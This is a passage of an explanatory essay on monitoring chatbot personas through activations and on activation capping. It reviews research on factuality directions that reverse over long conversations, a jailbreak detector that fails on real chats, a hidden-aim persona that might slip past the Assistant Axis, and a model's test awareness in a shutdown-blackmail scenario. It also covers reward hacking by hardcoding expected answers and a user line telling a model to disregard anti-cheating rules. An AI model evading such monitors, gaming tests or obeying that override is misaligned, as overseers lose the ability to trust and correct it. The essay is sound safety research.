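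A fixed monitor relies on the assumption that a direction represents the same thing at turn 60 as in the short exchanges used to find it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this assumption can fail badly for factuality.

They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and recorded the activations at the answer. A simple statistical classifier then found the direction that best separated true answers from false ones. To make it more reliable, the researchers included examples from an "opposite day" game in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose. They summed up how well the direction worked as

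margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer).

If the classifier gives the true answer to a question a score of 3 and the false answer −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the classifier now scores the false answer higher.

Lampinen and colleagues measured the margin during two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The direction kept working throughout for general science questions, but the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's own subject. The accuracy of the model's answers to questions about the chakra conversation also fell, from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

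In both conversations, the researchers replayed transcripts that the model had not written, so passing a drifted conversation to a different model could produce the same reversal in the new model. A version of the consciousness conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies gave similar results. When the transcript was a debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker.

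Openly fictional stories moved the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings barely moved after the model had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma. This is encouraging for users who write fiction, but the model was narrating in these tests. In the villain game described earlier, the chatbot speaks as the character, which is closer to the conversations that caused reversals.

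Suppose an operator builds a lie detector from a direction in a chatbot's activations that separates true from false statements in short test chats, and interrupts the chatbot whenever a statement registers as false. At the start of a conversation, "I have conscious experiences" triggers an interruption. After a long discussion of the model's inner life, the same sentence registers as true and no longer triggers one. A stricter threshold won't fix this, because true and false statements on this topic have switched order along the direction. A routine check with general-knowledge questions won't reveal the problem either, because the direction still works for those.

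Interventions can fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found a related direction and pushed the model's activations along it. This made "yes" more likely in an empty chat but less likely after the chakra conversation. But for the consciousness questions, the push worked the same way before and after the conversation, so success on one subject doesn't guarantee success on another.

The reversal can be at least partly undone. When a final exchange was added to the chakra conversation, in which the user asks for a review of the earlier replies and the model criticizes them, the readings moved part of the way back. The direction still did no better than chance at telling true answers from false ones on that subject. The model's self-criticism was scripted, so the test doesn't show whether a model in that state would have written it. The reversal also seems to depend on model size. It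 was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and barely present in the 4-billion version, so these results give no reason to expect today's much larger models to be immune.

None of this tested the Assistant Axis, which might be more reliable. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the factuality readings change because the model is playing a role, and what it treats as factual changes with the role. If so, a direction that identifies the role could keep its meaning while the factuality direction reverses. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied in detail, readings on the Assistant Axis fell as the replies became stranger.

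Lu and colleagues built the axis from answers to single questions and followed it for only 15 turns in their main conversations. Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and examined activations at a one-word answer instead of averaging over a whole reply. Neither study shows whether a given position on the axis still corresponds to the same behaviour after hundreds of turns. Researchers could check this by having people rate replies from turns 5, 50 and 500 without seeing the axis readings, then testing whether the axis ranks the replies equally well at each point.

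### A detector that failed on ordinary conversations

Another method that needs access to the model's internals shows how much can go wrong between a laboratory test and real traffic. It looks for jailbreaks using gradients, which describe how small changes to each of a model's weights would affect its output. The detector, GradSafe, pairs a user's message with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the score is

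S = cosine similarity (gradient for this message, average gradient for known unsafe requests).

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to several user messages at a time and kept the highest score in each conversation. With three messages at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached an AUC of 0.98 in separating 537 human-written jailbreaks from harmless AI-written conversations. When they replaced the AI-written conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, the AUC fell to 0.76. The alarm threshold that had flagged 9 per cent of the AI-written conversations flagged 91 per cent of the real ones.

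The detector did best when given one message at a time (AUC 0.81) and worst when given longer stretches or the whole history (about 0.74), probably because harmless messages diluted the signal. The one-message version did no better than chance on successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that escalates gradually, and the three-message version ranked those attacks as safer than ordinary chats. On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, every version was close to chance.

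GradSafe checks only the user's messages for unsafe requests, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately the Assistant Axis detects a persona. The warning about calibration still applies to the axis. Lu and colleagues worked out its normal range from prompted roles and default replies to a fixed list of questions. Real conversations contain bad grammar, pasted documents, jokes and half-finished games, so an operator would have to measure how often those produce low readings before choosing a limit.

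### A changed persona with an assistant's manner

The hardest persona to detect would be one that keeps the assistant's calm, professional voice. Suppose a chatbot has started presenting itself as having aims it hides from its developers, then goes back to helping the user compare pension plans. Its answers are polite and well organized, but they steer the user towards whatever serves those aims.

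The Assistant Axis might miss this. It is built by subtracting characters such as bards, ghosts and zealots from the default assistant, and these differ from the assistant in both manner and values. The resulting direction mixes the two, so a chatbot that keeps the assistant's manner may still score much like the assistant even if its values have changed. The evil vector has a related weakness. Its recipe keeps only answers in which a judge can see the trait, such as advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet, so the vector may capture open malice better than concealed malice.

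In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, the model played an information broker who helped clients trade on secrets. The character was businesslike but still registered far from the assistant, so the axis responds to more than theatrical language. However, the user had openly assigned the role, and the model had no reason to conceal it.

Measuring a model's preferences might expose a persona change that measuring its manner would miss. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it prefers a task. In the default assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model adopted an evil persona, the reading for phishing became high. An operator could give the model a few such tasks in a copy of the conversation and compare the readings with the default assistant's.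 However, the experiment did not involve a persona that was hiding.

Another approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two extra copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which pushes the descriptions to carry information about the activation. The main advantage over a persona vector is that nobody has to choose a trait beforehand.

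The researchers used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined on ethical grounds and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. A calm and proper reply can therefore accompany internal activity that the text doesn't reveal, though here that activity was suspicion of a test, which is very different from a hidden persona.

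The researchers' trial on a model they knew to be deliberately misaligned is a closer match. Automated investigators with the tool were better at working out what was wrong than those without it, sometimes without access to the model's training data. But an investigator can question a model at length, whereas a monitor has to judge one conversation as it happens. The tool's training also doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could include an invented detail as long as the rest allowed accurate rebuilding.

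Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may catch fewer problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

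### Cost and access

The methods differ greatly in how much work they require before and during a conversation.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Work during a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait vector | Activations | Graded replies to about 100 prompts | One projection per reply |
| Assistant Axis | Activations | About 330,000 graded role-play replies | One projection per reply |
| Factuality direction | Activations | Yes-or-no questions with known answers | Test questions in a copy of the session |
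| Gradient score | Weights and gradients | Gradients for known unsafe requests | One backward pass per user message |
| Translation into text | Activations, plus weights for training | Training two copies of the model | A written description of each activation checked |

A projection adds a few thousand multiplications for each token. A 32-billion-parameter model such as Qwen 3 32B already performs roughly 32 billion per token, so the user would notice no delay. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes more computation than reading the message does. Translating the activations into a written description requires a second large model to generate text, so an operator would probably reserve it for conversations flagged by a check that needs less computation.

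Developers have to repeat the preparation for each new model. A large developer can afford to generate the 330,000 replies used for the Assistant Axis, and a smaller set of roles might be enough, but a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would have to pay for new replies each time. A business that rents a model through an ordinary online interface normally receives only text, so it depends on the developer to run these checks.

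## Activation capping

Activation capping pushes a model's activations back toward the default assistant persona while the model is writing. It checks their projection on the Assistant Axis at every token and changes the activations only when the projection passes a set limit. Unlike a reminder, it adds no text that the model could work into its story. Lu and colleagues introduced the method together with the axis and found that it made two models much less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a dangerous character. There is much less evidence that it also works in long conversations.

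### How the cap works

At each capped layer, the software applies the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

*h* is the list of numbers the layer computes for one token, and the arrow means the result replaces *h*. *v* is the Assistant Axis at that layer, a list of the same size scaled to a length of 1. The projection of *h* onto the axis is ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, also written *h* · *v*. The limit is τ (tau), and min picks the smaller of the two values in the brackets.

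Suppose the limit is 5 and a token's projection is 2. The difference is 2 − 5 = −3, which is smaller than 0, so the rule subtracts −3*v*, which is the same as adding 3*v*. Because *v* has length 1, this raises the projection by 3, to the limit. If the projection is 6, the difference is 1, so the smaller value is 0 and the activations don't change. In both cases, the part of the activations at right angles to *v* stays the same.

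The name is slightly misleading because the rule sets a minimum, limiting how far the model can move away from the assistant. Replacing min with max turns the rule into an upper limit, which would suit a direction the operator wants less of, such as the evil vector.

An older and simpler method, activation steering, adds the same vector at every token. Adding 3*v* would also raise a projection of 2 to 5, but it would raise a projection of 6 to 9 even though nothing was wrong. Lu and colleagues tried this first. Steering the models towards the assistant made them give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks, mostly by redirecting the question instead of refusing. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, told to play an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. But constant steering can also damage a model's abilities, which is why Anthropic says it developed capping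 as a "light-touch" alternative.

### Choosing the limit and the layers

Lu and colleagues set the limit using the projections of 912,000 replies they had generated when mapping the characters. They tried four percentiles of this distribution, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving abilities. It is also roughly where the average default assistant reply lies. Since most of the replies came from prompts that assigned a role, and the assistant is at the high end of the axis, the 25th percentile is presumably counted down from the assistant's end. Counting from the other end would give a much weaker limit.

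A limit at the assistant's average is stricter than "light-touch" suggests. If the assistant's readings are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the limit, so the cap also changes the activations behind these ordinary replies. Most of these changes would be small. Anthropic writes that the method can leave most behaviour untouched, which could be true of what the user sees even if the cap often changes the activations.

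Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so later layers may be able to undo a correction made at only one layer. The researchers varied the number and position of the capped layers. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Eleven hundred jailbreaks

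The main test paired persona-based jailbreaks with harmful questions in 1,100 combinations, covering 44 categories of harm. Each jailbreak assigned the model a character likely to comply. Without a defence, the three models Lu and colleagues studied gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when asked the questions without a jailbreak. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 200.

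Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, or by roughly half according to Anthropic's summary. This is a large improvement, but many harmful answers remain. If a model complied with 80 per cent of the jailbreaks, a 60 per cent reduction would leave it complying with 32 per cent, still far above the rate without a jailbreak.

The researchers also ran the capped models on four benchmarks: 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on school mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. They included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected capping might weaken a model's softer skills. They found no overall loss in performance, and some scores rose slightly.

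Activation capping will probably do a little worse on new prompts than it did in these results. Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of limits and layers on the jailbreaks and benchmarks, then reported the best combination's scores on the same tests.

The test also provides little evidence about entrenchment. Each jailbreak assigned a character in the system prompt and asked a single question, so the context held no earlier replies in that character. A cap that overrides a new instruction might work less well after forty turns in character.

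### Three replayed conversations

For longer conversations, Lu and colleagues relied on case studies. They replayed conversations in which a model had drifted, using the same user messages but keeping the cap on throughout.

The first was the conversation described earlier, in which a user pressed Qwen about its consciousness and the uncapped model came to encourage the user's delusions. The capped model hedged appropriately and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. It still discussed whether an AI could be conscious, which Lu and colleagues consider better than flatly denying the possibility.

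The second was with the lonely user Qwen had promised to always be there for. The uncapped model also supported the user's idea of going off-grid and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With the cap, Qwen still offered emotional support but pointed the user towards other people.

The third user became attached to Llama, whose replies claimed a special relationship with them. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, the uncapped model's replies endorsed the idea. The capped model's replies identified the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress and suggested seeking connection with others. Lu and colleagues claim only that the uncapped replies were clearly worse, not that the capped ones were the best way to handle such a situation.

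These situations matter most for this kind of defence, but three conversations are too few to establish a success rate. Lu and colleagues chose them because the uncapped models had failed badly, and some reruns might have gone better even without a cap. They also used these conversations to confirm their chosen setting, so the test was not fully independent.

Reusing the same user messages makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic. In the replay, the third user still talks about leaving the world behind, even though the capped model never gave the encouragement that preceded this message in the original conversation. A real user might have calmed down, pushed harder or left for another chatbot. Lu and colleagues report that reusing the messages did not dramatically disrupt the flow of the conversations, but this doesn't show how users would have replied to the capped model.

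More importantly for entrenchment, the cap was on from the beginning. The capped models never built up a history of possessive or mystical replies, so the experiment tested prevention rather than recovery. An operator who notices a problem at turn 40 would switch on the cap with the earlier replies still in the context.

### A limit calibrated in English

The axis and the limit both came from English text, and the limit transfers badly to other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions sampled from the original study and translated by GPT-5.6 Sol.

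The other languages' axes had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 with the English one, ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Random variation explains only a small part of the difference, since two separately built English axes had a similarity of 0.97, and two Swahili ones 0.89. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one, though Chinese was an exception at 0.62.

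Yoo and colleagues then located the model's normal state in each language by averaging its activations when it answered without a system prompt. Across the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped, the English average was above the English limit, but the averages for all 30 other languages were below it. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in all 30, most strongly in the languages with the least text on the web.

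Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap, so we don't know whether this would make the replies worse. The assistant persona may really be weaker in Swahili, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with less training data. If so, an extra push toward that persona could help. But the English axis may instead measure the Swahili persona poorly, in which case the cap would distort replies that needed no correction.

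Their steering experiment suggests that the direction causes fewer problems than the limit. In nine languages, they combined a jailbreak that assigns a harmful character with 315 unsafe requests. Adding a vector towards the assistant reduced the share of these requests that received clear and useful help from 51 to 23 per cent. The English axis worked almost as well as each language's own, and the only statistically clear difference in favour of a language's own axis was 1.8 percentage points. An operator might therefore be able to keep one axis and set a separate limit for each language, though a user who switches languages mid-conversation would complicate this.

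### Capping in a reasoning model

Lu and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and they switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. The closest test on a reasoning model concerns cheating rather than character. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes giving Qwen3.5 27B programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests. The model could pass these tests only by reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure. For instance, it could write the expected answers into the program. The runs lasted up to 120 turns, and those used to develop the method averaged about 80,000 tokens.

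The researchers found a direction that separates reasoning in which the model decides to cheat from reasoning in which it declines. They capped the projection along this direction while the model was reasoning. They also found a direction towards reasoning that cites written principles against cheating, and set a lower limit on the projection along it. To check whether these limits reduced the model's ability, they gave it the same tasks with correct tests.

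| Intervention | Runs with cheating | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Upper limit on the cheating direction (five settings) | 0–10% | 72–77% |
| Constant push away from cheating (four settings) | 0–3% | 70–77% |
| Written principles in the prompt | 2% | 77% |
| Lower limit on the principles direction (three settings) | 10–22% | 73–82% |
| Constant push towards the principles (two settings) | 3% | 68–72% |

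The upper limit nearly eliminated cheating at its stricter settings without an obvious loss of ability. This is good evidence that capping can work during long stretches of reasoning and tool use. But each figure comes from only 60 runs. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the original solve rate is 65 to 83 per cent, so a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

Capping did no better than the constant push or the written principles. Meek and colleagues prefer it because it makes smaller changes to fewer tokens, which should reduce the risk of side effects. The written principles lost most of their benefit when the researchers added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it passing the tests. They did not report trying the same sentence against the cap.

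Lu and colleagues use a lower limit, and the table shows that lower limits reduced cheating less than anything else Meek and colleagues tried. The strongest lower limit on the principles direction left cheating in 10 per cent of runs, while a constant push in that direction reduced it to 3 per cent. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' results, because the principles direction had nothing to do with the assistant persona. But it does mean that success with an upper limit on a bad trait is weak evidence that a lower limit on a good trait will work.

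Nobody appears to have published a replication on a frontier model or on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Lu and colleagues say that tests on such models would help show how the assistant persona works in widely used products, and describe putting capping into production as an open challenge. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a research demonstration, lets visitors chat with capped and uncapped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side.

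### Costs that benchmarks can miss

Two studies of constant steering, both on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, give reason for caution about the finding that capping causes no overall loss. Capping should do less damage than constant steering because it doesn't act on every token, but the same tests could fail to detect the damage it does.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the strongest steering that kept the estimated loss on three benchmarks within a set allowance. With an allowance of 3 percentage points, 40 of the 55 chosen settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the allowance on new questions. But scores on a school mathematics test not used in the choice fell by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. Some steered replies also never ended. Lu and colleagues included the same mathematics test among their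 four benchmarks, so they would probably have seen that loss, but Raj's result is a reason to worry about the abilities they didn't test.

Capability benchmarks may miss a loss of coherence over a long conversation. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards and away from six character traits and had another model rate how clear and coherent the replies were. Under strong steering, the replies became incoherent, yet scores on a general knowledge benchmark changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for five of the six traits. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after the replies had begun to deteriorate. Lu and colleagues used the same instruction-following test and a harder version of the knowledge benchmark, so their scores could stay high even if a capped chatbot began to ramble at turn 40.

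The direction of the push matters too. Izawa and colleagues saw the sharpest collapse when they pushed models towards extreme characters and a slower decline when they suppressed a trait. Capping pushes models towards their usual behaviour, so it should be safer than pushing them towards extreme characters. Izawa and colleagues could also control the persona through just three attention heads in a single layer, with much less damage to coherence. Limiting capping to those heads might make it less damaging too, but neither team tested this.

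### Fiction and emotional support

A cap may intervene most where users least want it. Emotional disclosures and requests for a particular authorial voice are among the messages that move a model furthest from the assistant persona, so the cap would intervene heavily for people in distress and novelists. A murderer's monologue could start to sound businesslike, and a grieving user could get polite, impersonal advice.

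The evidence on emotional support is mildly reassuring. Capping did not reduce overall performance on the benchmarks, which included the test of emotional intelligence, and the capped Qwen remained supportive towards the isolated user. But short test problems and two or three conversations can't show whether people would find a capped chatbot cold. Blind human ratings of capped and uncapped replies would be a better test.

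There is even less evidence about how capping affects fiction. In the insider-trading case, the capped Qwen still played the information broker but redirected or refused the unethical requests, so the cap doesn't prevent all role-play. However, Lu and colleagues' four benchmarks don't measure creative writing, and a villainous broker who gave only lawful advice would make a story less interesting.

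Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. If these two states produce different activations, software might eventually be able to prevent the deeper state while still allowing role-play. The Assistant Axis isn't designed to distinguish them, because Lu and colleagues built it by contrasting the assistant with ordinary prompted roles.

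For now, an operator could leave the cap off during fiction unless the persona persists outside the story. This avoids disrupting the villain game, but the operator would then apply the cap only after the persona has entered the transcript.

### A good assistant can still do harm

Keeping a model close to the assistant doesn't guarantee that it behaves well. In the previous section, the replies at (3, 0) and (0, 4) stood for the angel and the demon, and both had a projection of 2.4. With a limit of 5, the cap adds the same vector, (2.08, 1.56), to both, moving them to (5.08, 1.56) and (2.08, 5.56). They are still as far apart as before, so the cap makes the demon more like an assistant without removing whatever distinguishes it from the angel.

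The essay *The Assistant Axis: Shortcomings Stabilizing Interaction Dynamics*, by the AI HEART Project, takes the objection further by arguing that a chatbot can harm people without leaving its assistant role, for example by complying too readily, becoming emotionally over-involved or repeatedly going over the same worries with a user. It also argues that a cap could stop a chatbot from becoming less helpful when that is the safe response to a request. The essay reports no experiments, but it cites a blog post by a jailbreaker, who says in the title that steering towards the assistant increases harmful compliance.

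Lu and colleagues' results address part of this objection. The default assistant persona includes refusing dangerous requests, so moving a model closer to it need not make the model comply more. In their tests, the model complied much less. However, they did not measure over-involvement or shared rumination across a long conversation, and the capped models still gave some harmful answers, so the objection has some force. Adding an upper limit on a harmful trait, as Meek and colleagues did for cheating, might catch some of what the axis misses, but this combination is untested for personas.

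### Who can apply a cap

A company that rents a closed model can't read or cap the model's activations. The provider could apply the cap itself or offer it as a setting, and anyone running an open-weight model can use the code that Lu and colleagues published. Other developers have to rely on what they put in the context. For example, the anchor from *ContextEcho*, a short scripted exchange that restored the assistant's style in coding sessions, works through an ordinary API.

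### When the cap comes off

Capping changes the model's activations but not the text already in the conversation. This may not matter much if the cap is on from the first turn, because the replies are then in the assistant's voice. If the operator turns it on late, the earlier replies in the changed persona stay in the conversation, and the persona could return as soon as the operator removes the cap. None of these studies tested this directly.

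The closest evidence is the experiment in which Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations for Qwen's earlier replies. Besides asking the model who it was, they asked 12 other questions about its experiences, AI morality and safety, and graded the answers from 0 for a normal assistant to 9 for the conscious-AI persona. The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1, so it removed much of the persona but not all of it.

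Such a correction may not last. When a conversation moves to another server, providers usually recompute the stored activations from the text, and switching to a different model always requires this. Unless the software repeats the edit, recomputing restores the uncorrected activations. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a finding by Ududec and colleagues that it is difficult to steer a model back after it has taken on an evil persona during a conversation, so the problem may be worse for some personas than for others.

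Researchers could test this by letting a persona develop for 5, 20 or 60 turns, capping the next ten replies, then lifting the cap and sending an ordinary request. They could compare the results with conversations where they also replaced the old replies. Ten capped replies might be enough to re-establish the assistant, since recent replies seem to influence a model more than older ones. But until someone runs the experiment, an operator who caps a conversation late should leave the cap on or remove the old replies before lifting it.
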